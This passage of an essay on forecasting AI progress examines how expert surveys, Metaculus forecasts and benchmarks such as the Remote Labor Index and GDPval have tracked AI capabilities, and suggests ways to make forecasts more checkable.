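In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored the 2016 forecasts. Its analyst judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened; the researchers' answers had implied that about nine would. The analyst also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

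The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. They therefore showed no general tendency to expect milestones too early. But 0.21 isn't much better than they would have scored by always saying 50%, and several of the rulings were debatable.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came before the median date and none came after it. Some had happened before the survey. A program beat poker champions in 2019, for example, but the researchers expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that researchers had thought were four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks also correlated only weakly with the real order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

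Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a time span that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever year it is. The typical predicted date was three years later in 2022 than in 2016. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer that year.

Other surveys partly support him. In the peer-reviewed version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents to the newer surveys predicted later dates than those in 2016 had for 15 of the 18 tasks compared. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers in a separate 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

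### Forecasts after a striking new system

If observers overrate AI capabilities right after a salient improvement, forecasts made at that time should be too early. The 2022 and 2023 surveys allow a rough check, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between them. In 2022, researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, they put that date at 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

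The researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT, but recent progress in mathematics suggests that at least some of their dates were still too late. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 more years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. Three years later, in November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the work, so the proof doesn't strictly meet the milestone, but 2050 now looks too late.

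The forecasts on Metaculus look more like overreaction. Alexander describes how the forecast date for an early form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, then rose by about 15 years without any obvious reason. The economists' model of overreaction predicts this rebound as the news gets old. But in the spring of 2022 the date fell again, to even earlier than 2033, which suggests that the forecasters themselves had come to see their first reaction as more accurate than the 15-year revision.

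The systems that impressed the public most had little effect on forecasts. The forecast date moved earlier in 2022, just as Google released PaLM, a language model that few people outside the field noticed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the date. Some forecasters explained that PaLM had confirmed that larger models would keep getting better. They were judging the speed of progress more than the quality of any one system.

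The AI Impacts surveys asked about speed as well. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the gap to human performance had closed in that time. If a share *f* of the gap closed in *t* years, steady progress would close the rest in

*years left = t × (1 − f) ÷ f*

A researcher who has seen a fifth of the gap close in five years should expect the rest to take another 20 years at the same pace. A researcher who is too impressed and thinks two fifths has closed will expect it to take only 7.5, because the mistake makes the remaining gap look smaller and past progress look faster.

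Grace and colleagues extrapolated the real answers in a similar way and got a median of 19 years. When they asked directly when machines would outperform people at every task, the answer was 24 years. When they asked about every occupation, the answer was 93 years, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. This small change in the question moved the date by 69 years, far more than the overly impressed researcher's mistake would.

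### Two measures of the same autumn's AI

The choice of test can make just as much difference. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects that people had already completed, and measures the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%.

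A month earlier, OpenAI had published *GDPval* (2025), in which experienced professionals compared AI and human work from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Both figures measure how often AI matched a professional, so most of the difference must come from the kind of work and how strictly people judged it. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and any files needed, and most called for something like a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The Remote Labor Index used complete projects, including animation, architecture and product design.

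Neither measure has an obvious parity score, but one standard is the score a second professional of equal skill would get. If there were no ties, that would be about 50%, because judges would prefer the first professional's work about half the time. By that standard, AI was 2.4 points short on GDPval and 47.5 points short on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who followed only GDPval could reasonably have expected parity within months, while someone who followed only the Remote Labor Index, and guessed that AI's 2.5% score represented one year's progress, would have expected to wait another 19 years.

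In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The forecaster who expected a 19-year wait had measured the gap correctly, undistorted by a favorable first impression, but had underestimated the speed of improvement. The best score rose by 38.8 points in little more than a year, about 15 times as fast as the forecaster had assumed.

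At that speed, AI would reach 50% in about three months and 100% in about a year and a half. The first is a better estimate of parity if the 50% standard is right, but neither is reliable, because the projects that AI still fails are presumably harder and the estimate of speed depends heavily on a single model. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Someone who knew only those scores would have expected AI to take more than a year and a half to reach 50%.

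A forecast of when AI will "do freelance work as well as people" depends on the kind of work, the score that counts as success, and which models the forecaster has seen. A forecaster who doesn't specify these can be wrong by years even if they judge every system's quality correctly.

### Ways to make a better forecast

The simplest improvement is to forecast the result of a named test instead of an impression. "In a repeat of the customer-service study, listeners will pick out the person less than 55% of the time" is much harder to reinterpret than "Synthetic speech will sound human by 2028", which leaves everyone free to decide later what "human" meant. Some evidence suggests that people can make such forecasts well. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, but too low on AI companies'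 revenue growth and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Those forecasts looked only a year ahead, though, and the AI Impacts researchers had a much harder job.

A named test may also measure the wrong thing, as SQuAD did for people who cared about reading in general. Even careful wording leaves room for argument. One of the 2016 milestones was to beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft 2 at least half the time. The analyst at Rethink Priorities at first counted it as reached because a program had beaten professionals that often. After readers objected, the analyst decided that "the best" probably meant the very best players and reversed the ruling.

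The speed of progress is easier to estimate when the same judges rate old and new systems together, since scores from separate tests aren't comparable. For example, a fresh panel could rate last year's synthetic voice, this year's and a human speaker in one blind test. This takes more work than comparing published scores, and it requires keeping the old recordings. Judges may also rate the old voice lower after hearing a strong new one, which makes progress look too fast. It is safer to have them pick out the human in pairs, once against the old voice and once against the new.

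Before a new system comes out, a forecaster can also write down what the current one still lacks. Steve Newman could have done this at SIGGRAPH by noting that the adventurer's hair didn't move properly. The list gives a rough check on how well people understand the gap. If users complain about ten flaws after the next release and only four were on the list, it probably covered less than half of what was wrong, and the forecaster should allow more time for the gap to close.

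It is hard to forecast when a gap will close because some flaws stay hidden until a system has overcome earlier ones. Newman makes this argument in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 Second Thoughts post, using driverless cars as his main example. Engineers first had to keep a car in its lane. The companies learned only after cars were driving among the public that people would put traffic cones on the hoods to confuse them, or that a car might drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete. The remaining gap can therefore seem to grow as the system improves, even if nobody was overly impressed by it.

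Newman concluded that forecasts that extrapolate from what AI can already do are always likely to be too optimistic. For the Remote Labor Index, extrapolating from 2.5% would have been far too pessimistic. But he also warned that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly, and his conclusion was about general intelligence, which may still hold surprises of the wet-concrete kind.

Waiting until judges have used a system extensively is the surest way to find flaws that first-time users miss, but also the slowest. Developers have already replaced the models whose articles the experienced editors recognized so well in the 2025 study. If scores can rise by almost 39 points in a year, an evaluation that takes a year may describe a system nobody uses any more. Judges who know the previous version well are a reasonable compromise, since some of those editors also recognized text from models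 they had never used.

How long to wait before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A publisher thinking of dismissing its translators can spend a few months on careful comparison, because it would struggle to get them back. A bank that identifies customers by their voices has more reason to act early. Dropping voice identification a year too soon would lose it some convenience, but its customers may lose their savings if it still relies on voices a year after clones become good enough to fool it.
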